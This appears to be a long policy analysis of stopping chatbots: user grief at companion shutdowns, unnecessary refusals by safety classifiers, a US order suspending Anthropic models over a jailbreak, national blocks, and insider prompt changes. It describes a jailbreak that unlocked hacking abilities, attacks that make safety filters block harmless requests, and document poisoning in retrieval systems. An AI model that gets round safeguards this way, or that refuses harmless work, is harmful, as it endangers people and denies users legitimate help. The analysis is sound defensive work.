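A companion app called Soulmate closed later in 2023. Jaime Banks, a professor at Syracuse University, asked 58 of its users open-ended questions in the days around the shutdown. Most described the shutdown as a literal or metaphorical death, and most coped by saving their companion's personality to recreate it on another app. A few told her they were only disappointed, according to Syracuse University iSchool. Futurism describes one user who asked her companion whether she should recreate it elsewhere. It told her not to, and she held a farewell ritual instead.

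The broadest evidence comes from *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which lists 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company changed or ended an AI companion. Safety or regulation was a reason for half of them. For 19 of the 30, the researchers analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it, and compared them with three unrelated forums to account for other events. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts all rose immediately after the change. The rise tended to be larger when the change removed more of what sustained the relationship, and when the company gave users little help with the transition.

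The results probably overstate the effect of a typical change. Except for complete losses of access, the list includes only events that users publicly complained about, so it omits changes they accepted quietly. The analysis also tracks posts across a whole community, and distressed posts can increase because distressed people have come to the forum. Even so, a rise in suicidal language is a good reason to have support ready before stopping a service.

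### GPT-4o's two departures

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the model for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it, often for work. One user called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". A friendlier replacement would not have helped that user much. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people writing for an audience may exaggerate.

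OpenAI prepared better for the second removal. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). It had added controls for warmth and enthusiasm to newer models, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, though that would be 500,000 people on a service with 500 million daily users.

Two weeks' notice did not prevent another protest. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that activity peaked around the final retirement. By then the campaign was organised and its members averaged about ten posts each, so notice may still have helped individuals despite the peak. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship and 28% cited the lack of an equivalent alternative.

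Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that some people prepared their own substitutes for GPT-4o. They could do so partly because OpenAI kept the model available to developers. A homemade version may lack ChatGPT's crisis classifiers and alerts, so withdrawing a model can move the most attached users somewhere less safe.

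A company may be right to withdraw a model even if losing it distresses users. OpenAI had reported less unhealthy emotional reliance with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, and strong grief may be a sign of that reliance. Restoring GPT-4o relieved the distress but gave people back a model that OpenAI considered worse in this respect.

### Ending chats for under-18s

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). This affected about 10% of 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The company first limited these users to two hours a day. After the ban, they could still read their old chats, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*.

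Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, supported the ban but feared that some children would be at risk of self-harm if they lost a companion too quickly. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, she warned parents that a child might feel as if a best friend had died. Robbie Torney of the nonprofit Common Sense Media wanted a slower reduction and help reaching clinicians. KQED also describes a 14-year-old Florida boy who fell in love with a chatbot and became despondent after his mother took away his phone. She later interpreted his state before his death as a mixture of withdrawal and grief. One case can't separate the effect of losing the chatbot from that of the long conversations before it.

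Some users may be better off months after a stop, even if they feel worse in the first weeks. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. Nearly two-thirds of the sample dropped out, and the study did not randomly assign users to keep or give up their companions. But if the finding is right, a study that ends after 14 days will record the early harm of a stop and finish before the benefit appears.

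When China's rules on emotional AI services took effect in July 2026, Alibaba shut down the companions on its Qwen chatbot the same day, while ByteDance gave Doubao users three months to move theirs to a sister app. Nobody appears to have compared how the two groups of users fared. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* interviewed several Doubao users, who were unhappy despite the extra time, and two who tried the sister app were disappointed with it. One woman, who had modelled her companion on a former boyfriend, would gladly have paid to get it back even though it had made her cling to the past.

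### Harmless requests that trigger a safeguard

Most unnecessary restrictions are much smaller than an outage. A classifier wrongly flags a harmless request, and the chatbot refuses it or passes it to a weaker model. Each mistake may waste only a few minutes of the user's time, but a large service can make thousands a day without anyone calling it an outage.

Claude Fable 5 drew complaints over its limits on AI research. After the government ordered its withdrawal, it returned with a classifier that also interrupted harmless coding. Anthropic's retraining of its biology classifier showed that a company can sometimes reduce such false alarms without removing the safeguard.

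OpenAI rerouted sensitive chats to a reasoning model even when users had chosen a different one. On 27 September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the switch could happen mid-conversation. About 8% of the #keep4o posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about rerouting and similar interventions. Someone who has just confided in a chatbot may take a sudden change of tone as a rejection. But the stronger model may notice a danger that the first one missed. To judge whether rerouting is worthwhile, a company needs to know how many of the rerouted chats involved real risk, and how many people stopped talking after the switch.

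Researchers measure unnecessary refusals with harmless questions that look dangerous. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, has 250 of them, such as how to "kill" a computer process. It also has 200 unsafe questions, because a chatbot that answered everything would get a perfect score on the harmless ones. Real traffic gives a better idea of how often a chatbot refuses unnecessarily. In early 2025, Anthropic researchers tested classifiers designed to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and found that they raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. The increase was small enough to be chance, but if it was real, a service with ten million conversations a day would refuse 38,000 more of them.

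Both measurements are old by the standards of current models. OpenAI acknowledged in January 2026 that ChatGPT still needed work on "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses", but did not say how often these responses occur.

### When a stop is worth the risk

A company can compare the two kinds of mistake with a simple rule. Let p be the probability that the emergency is real, L the harm that a justified stop prevents, and C the harm that an unnecessary stop causes. Stopping is better than carrying on when

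p × L > (1 − p) × C

or, rearranged,

p > C / (C + L)

If L is 20 times C, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. A company that always stopped the service at exactly that probability would, on average, find no real emergency in 20 of 21 cases, though stopping was the right choice each time. Managers should therefore judge an engineer by what she knew when she acted, not by whether the emergency turned out to be real.

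The engineer can estimate p from past alarms. If 30 of the last 100 alarms of the same kind were real, p starts at about 30%, and a second test can raise or lower it.

L is the harm a stop prevents minus the harm it causes. It has to be a net figure because users attached to a companion grieve even when the stop is justified. Suppose the operator of the companion app with 200,000 daily users suspects that an update is encouraging dangerous behaviour, and that the fault, if real, would do 100 units of harm. The figures in this example are invented.

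| Stop | Harm prevented if the fault is real | Harm the stop causes (C) | L | Stop when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the app and show an error page | 100 | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Close the characters but offer a plain assistant and old chats | 100 | 15 | 85 | 15% |
| Return to the previous version | 95 | 5 | 90 | 5% |
| Turn off role play only | 20 | 2 | 18 | 10% |

A better fallback lowers the probability of a fault at which closing the characters is justified from 30% to 15%. With a rollback, the company can act at about 5%. The rollback would be the best of the four options even if the fault were certain, since it would prevent 95 units of harm and cause 5. Turning off role play causes the least harm but needs stronger evidence than a rollback, because it would miss most of the fault. A narrower stop justifies acting sooner only if it reduces the harm from stopping by a larger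 proportion than it reduces the protection.

The same rule applies to refusals. Suppose 100 of the ten million daily conversations are dangerous, and the classifier catches 90 of them while wrongly refusing 38,000 others. Refusing is worthwhile only if a correct refusal prevents at least 422 times as much harm as a mistaken one causes. Blocking help with a biological weapon easily meets that standard, unlike blocking a tasteless joke. If having a weaker model answer the flagged requests were as safe as refusing them and caused a tenth of the inconvenience, the required ratio would fall to about 42.

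The rule assumes that the company must decide immediately. If a fault causes harm over days and a check takes 40 minutes, checking first is usually better. The rule also treats each stop separately, although repeated false alarms make users less likely to trust the next warning and can cause alarm fatigue among staff.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows L and C well. If L could be between 2 and 50 times C, the threshold could be anywhere from 33% to 2%. The company can still act confidently when p is 60% or 0.5%, but at 10% the rule does not settle whether to stop. A small, reversible stop is then sensible because it limits the harm from a wrong decision while staff learn more.

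Even with perfect estimates, a company would still have to decide how to weigh harms that fall on different people. A stop might protect 20 people from serious danger and upset 100,000 others for an evening. Adding up the harm assumes that upsetting enough people for an evening can be worse than a death, which many people would reject. A company could instead give priority to any credible threat to life, and use the rule to choose the least harmful stop that removes the threat. It should also leave its own lost revenue out of C, because including it would set the threshold too high.

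The harm from a faulty chatbot and the harm from shutting it down sometimes fall on the same people. Users who spend hours a day with a companion chatbot are the most exposed to its faults and the most hurt by its removal. Their protests are good evidence of the harm from shutting it down, but little evidence of the harm from leaving it running.

### Making a stop less painful

Unlike a planned retirement, an emergency stop leaves no time to prepare, so the company has to write its messages and build its tools beforehand.

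| Measure | Planned retirement | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Several weeks, inside the app | A message as soon as the stop begins |
| Saved chats | Export before and after the closing date | Old chats stay readable while the model is off |
| Gradual stop | Daily limits that fall in stages | Only for parts that are safe to leave running |
| Human support | Extra staff at the announcement and the end | A crisis line on screen, and staff on call |
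| Return date | A clear statement that the change is permanent | The time of the next update, then a date once engineers have a tested repair |

Some experimental evidence supports giving users notice. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a warning before an immersive AI conversation ended reduced feelings of loss, particularly among more attached people. The experiment does not show how many weeks' notice a company should give someone who has used a companion for years. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) advises business customers to plan for a shutdown, which is easier if the supplier has named a fallback in advance.

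Exported chats let people keep their memories and move to another service. In an emergency, the company can let people read old chats without running the model, as long as it stores the chats separately. But the export may include the faulty model's bad advice, and a new chatbot that reads the export may continue in the same style. The company should label the affected messages and leave out any that contain instructions for self-harm.

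Reducing access in stages suits a harm that builds up slowly, such as dependence. But each extra week prolongs that harm, so the company should set an end date and watch for users who get worse. If a model is encouraging suicide, the company should stop it at once. It can still keep everything else that comforts people, including old chats and a way to reach a human.

Support staff should know that the loss can feel real and not tell a grieving user that the chatbot was only software. Banks warns that people may otherwise grieve deeply without support. The company can tell moderators of user forums about a planned change in advance, since many people will go there first. It can also avoid announcing the change late on a Friday, when fewer staff are working. It should contact users who recently showed signs of crisis, if they have agreed to be contacted.

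It is less clear whether to promise a return. De Freitas and colleagues found that the chance to restore an old companion reduced mourning but did not eliminate it. Among participants whose companion had not changed, the same offer raised mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden change. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, read about 800 Reddit posts and found that people who believed a loss was reversible often got stuck trying to fix it. One person described a "cyclical sequence of pain" from repeatedly loading old conversations into new chats.

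These findings are compatible if the offer to restore a companion is real. A company that expects to bring a character back on Thursday should say so, and update users that day even if the repair is late. If it has decided never to bring the character back, it should say that. Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose designing an ending that gives people closure and encourages them towards human relationships, but they have not tested whether it reduces distress. Until someone tests this, a short message written by clinicians seems safer than a farewell generated by a model the company has just judged unsafe.

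## Shutdown powers used by governments, attackers and insiders

A government can order a company to stop its chatbot, an attacker can trick the chatbot's safety filters into refusing harmless requests, and an employee can stop it by changing its live settings. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether such a stop was justified. People who are very familiar with the June 2026 US order against two of Anthropic's models still disagree about it.

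### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, especially against help with hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Anthropic had told the government about the Fable release several times and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

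On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. By Friday morning at least five other companies had called too. An official told Axios that the administration then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company was told in a 1pm call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details.

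The order reached Anthropic at 5:21pm. It required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the US or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The order had not required a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. Users lost access to Fable by about 10pm. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

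### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

The next day, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had acted "reluctantly" when Amodei refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. In Sacks' view, the jailbreak gave users of the public model access to the hacking abilities of Mythos. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global (2026)). Anonymous sources suggested that officials feared a China-linked group would use the jailbreak, though nobody has confirmed this.

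In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws. It argued that recalling a model on those grounds would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard were applied to every company. In its later tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report.

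Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report, agreed that the researchers had asked for ordinary defensive work. Anthropic had brought her in, so she was not fully independent. The government has not published its own evaluation, so outsiders have much more evidence from one side than the other.

But the officials did not have those test results on the Friday. Anthropic had itself considered the first Mythos model too dangerous to release widely, and *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a security researcher who thought the government had simply taken the company at its word. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer's analysis from Centre Law Group, defends stopping access first and examining the technical merits afterwards. Under the rule in the previous section, even a small chance of a severe cyberattack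 can justify a brief stop, but 18 days is harder to justify that way because the evidence improved within the first few days.

The legal basis was also uncertain. The order relied on a power over emerging technologies and a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). For years the export control bureau had advised companies that using cloud software remotely was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to change that. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) still found the authority plausible, at least for the model's weights and some dangerous outputs.

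### Was a narrower response possible?

The government could have limited the order in at least two ways. It could have exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the start, which would have let them help with the repair. Two weeks later, it sent a second letter allowing those staff and some "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The order could also have named the countries that worried officials instead of covering all foreigners. Anthropic says it was already blocking foreign adversaries, so such an order might have changed little, but Britons and Canadians would have kept their access.

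Anthropic had fewer options once the order arrived. A chatbot account typically requires an email address, and a user's internet address shows only their rough location, so neither reveals citizenship. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* adds that location would not identify a foreign engineer in a San Francisco office. Limiting access to American business customers would not have solved the problem, because they employ foreigners too.

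Before the order, Anthropic might have done better to send all requests to find software flaws to the weaker Opus 4.8 for a few days while it examined Amazon's report. Fable already passed some risky requests to that model. The change would have annoyed programmers and security teams but left everyone else with Fable. Whether it would have satisfied officials depends on whose account of Friday's calls is right. If officials never explained the threat, Anthropic could not have known which requests to redirect.

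### Eighteen days offline

Fable had been public for only three days, so few people can have grown attached to it the way others had to GPT-4o. Most of the known harm was to people's work. Legion, a legal software startup, sued the government on 23 June. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable* quotes the lawsuit's claim that each day of the order "sidelines its engineers". Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned clients that companies whose software automatically adopts the newest model also risked an interruption, even if they employed no foreigners.

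Security teams lost a tool for finding weaknesses before criminals do. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They feared AI companies would now remove abilities that defenders rely on.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to find and fix security risks itself, tell officials about malicious use and contribute to standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models. Its new classifier blocked the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also raised more false alarms. Some users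 complained that the model now refused basic biology questions.

Legion dropped its lawsuit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the court never ruled on whether the order was lawful.

### Two lessons from the same order

Representative Ted Lieu, who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, thinks the episode shows that the government needs better powers. In *AI is already too powerful* (2026), he argues that officials had to improvise with a trade law that offered "nothing between 'do nothing' and a shutdown felt around the world". He wants a law with graded steps, so that the government restricts a model first and shuts it down only if nothing less will work. He and three other members of Congress also asked the Commerce Department for its evidence, its legal authority and its criteria for restoring access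 in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, draws the opposite lesson, arguing that any administration can now use the same tool against a company it dislikes, without publishing criteria or proving harm. There was some reason to suspect that the administration disliked Anthropic, because in February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models after the company refused to allow their use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug?* notes that a federal judge found the Pentagon's measures in that dispute appeared designed to punish Anthropic.

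That history doesn't prove that the June order was also a punishment. A company with a large stake in Anthropic's success had warned the government, and the government lifted the order after a repair. Outsiders could have had trouble telling an honest overreaction from a pretext.

Later events support part of R Street's argument. The President's executive order of 2 June had made early government access to new models voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing. But in July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow that voluntary path, a threat that means the scheme is not entirely voluntary.

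Lieu is right that officials lacked intermediate options, but his bill might not have provided them in this case. The jailbreak fits none of the bill's four kinds of incident, because a jailbroken model that obeys its user has not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything or pursued its own goal, and nobody had died. Even with the bill in force, officials would probably have turned to export controls again.

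In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The bill would let the government block a model only for an imminent and foreseeable risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, DC. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that no other agency could suspend a model.

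These terms would make arbitrary shutdowns much harder, but would also hinder justified ones. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes safety advocates' anger that the company had drafted such high barriers to stopping its own products. Anthropic agreed to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. The draft would offer almost nothing for consumer chatbots, because a model that encouraged suicide would not meet any of its conditions, however many people it harmed.

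### Italy, Indonesia and Malaysia

Other governments have stopped chatbots with more ordinary laws. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, which had acted against Replika eight weeks earlier, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. The authority cited a leak of some users' chat titles and payment details, the lack of an age check, and the lack of a legal basis for training ChatGPT on personal data. OpenAI blocked users in Italy. The authority soon published its conditions, and the service returned on 28 April with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training.

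Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia blocked it the next day, because it was still producing sexualised images of real people. Malaysia's regulator had already sent X and xAI two notices, and judged that their replies relied too heavily on users reporting abuse.

| Order | Legal basis | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT | EU data protection law | About four weeks | New privacy controls and an age check |
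| Indonesia, Grok | A 2020 regulation that makes platforms keep out prohibited content | About three weeks | Conditional return after written commitments from X |
| Malaysia, Grok | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | 12 days | Return after X added safeguards |
| US, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export control law | 18 days | A new classifier and promises of cooperation |

The two blocks on Grok may have worked. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, including for paying users. But Britain and California had also opened investigations that week, so the change can't be credited to the blocks alone. The blocks also cut people off from the whole chatbot, when the harm came from its image tool.

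Italy's order was easier to obey than the American one because it depended on where users were, but users still found ways around it. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for avoiding censorship rose. A national block may therefore inconvenience most people only briefly and do little to protect users who are determined to get around it.

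### Internet shutdowns and the deleted copies of "1984"

Governments that have shut down the internet have tended to do it again. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. India, which had 84 of them, has unusually detailed rules. Its Supreme Court ruled in January 2020 that the government must publish each shutdown order, that a shutdown must be temporary and proportionate, and that people can challenge it in court. Later that year the government limited each order to 15 days.

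These safeguards were weaker in practice. Kashmir did not get high-speed mobile internet back until February 2021, 18 months after losing it and more than a year after the ruling. A parliamentary committee found in 2021 that the national government kept no records of shutdowns across the country. An expiry date does little if officials can keep issuing new orders, and people can't challenge orders they haven't seen. Shutdowns may also fail to achieve their purpose. Rydzak (2019), in *Of Blackouts and Bandhs*, found that violence during Indian protests tended to increase when the internet was off.

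Blocking a chatbot does less damage than shutting down the internet, which can cut people off from their families, banks and emergency services. The two are most alike when a government wants to silence criticism, because chatbots also answer questions about politics.

Companies can misuse a remote switch without any government involvement. In July 2009 Amazon discovered that a seller had no right to sell electronic editions of George Orwell's "1984" and "Animal Farm". It deleted the books from the Kindles of customers who had bought them and refunded the customers. Justin Gawronski, a school student, lost access to the notes he had made for an assignment, and sued. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called the deletion "stupid".

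Amazon had a legal problem, but it could have stopped further sales without deleting the copies it had already sold. In the settlement, it promised not to delete American customers' books remotely except in listed circumstances, such as a court order, a refund or malicious code. A chatbot company could make a similar promise about saved chats and memories, since stopping a model rarely requires deleting what a user has written.

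### Attacks that make safety filters refuse everyone

An attacker can make a chatbot useless to victims by causing its safety filter to block their harmless requests. Most attacks on these filters instead try to get something harmful past them. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) reports that hiding about 30 characters of innocent-looking text in users' requests made Llama Guard 3, a filter that Meta publishes, block more than 97% of them.

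That figure comes from the easiest case for an attacker. The researchers could study the filter's inner workings, which companies usually keep secret, and they assumed the attacker could already insert text into other people's requests. That assumption is most plausible where a chatbot reads material from strangers. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, in *Machine Against the RAG* (2024), showed that planting a single document in the collection a system searches could stop the system from answering a chosen question.

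A company can reduce the damage by checking outside material separately from the user's own words. If only the outside material triggers the filter, the software answers without it. This requires an extra check on every request that includes outside material, and the answer may leave out something important. A company should never automatically suspend an account based on a filter result alone, because an attacker could then get a victim's account suspended as well.

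Attackers could also set off the alarms to get a healthy update reversed. On the hypothetical service with a million replies an hour, an update on 5% of traffic produces 50,000. If attackers coaxed the updated version into about 250 extra harmful replies an hour, the measured rate would rise from 1% to 1.5%, and the software would reverse the update in about six hours. Comparing the new version with the old one prevents this as long as the company assigns accounts at random and attackers can't tell which version they have, because they will raise both rates equally. Grading no more than one reply per account each day would force attackers to use thousands of accounts, but the alarm would also take longer to detect a fault that mainly affects heavy users.

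### False reports

A group can get something removed from a platform by reporting it many times. In December 2021 Meta announced that it had removed a network in Vietnam whose members filed hundreds or sometimes thousands of false complaints against critics of the government. People could use the same tactic against a companion character they disapprove of, or against a rival's app in an app store.

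The obvious defence against false reports is to investigate each report and stop something only after staff have reproduced the fault. The number of reports is a poor guide, whether high or low. Tessa's first known warning came from one specialist, while the thousands of #keep4o posts were organised and largely sincere, so a rule that discards coordinated complaints would discard many honest ones. However, a real fault continues while staff check it. For a severe allegation, the company could hide only the character concerned for a day during the check and tell its creator how to appeal. Appeals also need staff, and creators of harmful characters will use them too.

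Well-informed people or companies that report a problem may have interests of their own. Amazon sells AI models and also invests in Anthropic, and the other companies that called officials in June have not explained why they did. There is no evidence that any of them acted in bad faith. A regulator can address possible conflicts of interest by having its own experts repeat the test before acting, which in June might have taken a day or two.

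### Changes from inside

Employees may be able to edit a filter that outsiders would have to trick. In February 2025 users found that xAI had told Grok to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had thought the change would help. In May, after Grok began bringing up "white genocide", xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and changed Grok's prompt at about 3:15am on 14 May. Outsiders can't check either of xAI's explanations.

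Neither change stopped Grok, but someone with the same access could turn off an alarm or withdraw a model. A Twitter customer support worker did something similar in November 2017, deactivating Donald Trump's account on their last day at work. Twitter restored it after 11 minutes. The short interruption suggests that a company can let one person carry out a limited shutdown if other staff learn of it immediately and can reverse it.

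Every change that weakens a safeguard should require a second person's approval. This slows urgent repairs. When OpenAI's staff edited ChatGPT's prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce its flattery, such a rule would have required them to get a colleague's approval at that hour. The software must also enforce the rule, because xAI already had a review process in May and it was bypassed. Even an enforced rule won't restrain an owner who can dismiss both the person making the change and the person approving it.

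xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after the May incident so that outsiders could spot strange instructions. Publishing the prompts also helps people who want to get around them, and a published prompt is useful only if it matches the one in use.

### Limits on the power to stop

| Threat | Safeguard | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A government acts on a vague danger or a grudge | Written triggers | Harms that nobody listed are harder to stop |
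| An order outlasts its reason | An expiry date | A dangerous model may return because officials missed a deadline |
| Officials keep an order secret | A public log | Early details may help attackers |
| An order is unlawful or too broad | Court review | Judges need time and expert advice |
| A filter or false reports shut out a user | A quick appeal to a person | Staff time, and appeals from real abusers |
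| An employee changes live settings | A second person's approval | Slower urgent repairs |

Written triggers work best when they describe a harm and the evidence for it. A trigger worded as "a threat to national security" would have allowed almost any order in June. A trigger could instead apply only if the model gives attackers a serious ability they can't get from other public models. Officials would then have had to compare Fable with its rivals, which was the main point in dispute. The comparison takes time, so a law could allow a shutdown of two or three days while experts make it.

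The government can publish an order's date, scope, legal basis and expiry date in a public log at once, and add the technical evidence after the company has fixed any jailbreak it describes. In June the government published none of this at first, and Just Security had to infer the likely legal basis from news reports. Companies could keep a similar log of their own broad stops, excluding individual users' cases.

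Court review has to be fast to be of much use. Legion sued 11 days after the order, and the dispute ended a week later. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, an appeal would first go to the department that issued the order, and the department could take a week to answer. Customers should also be able to appeal, because a company may not want to fight an agency that will examine its next model. More appeals would add delay and expense, but a court could limit both by hearing one representative case.
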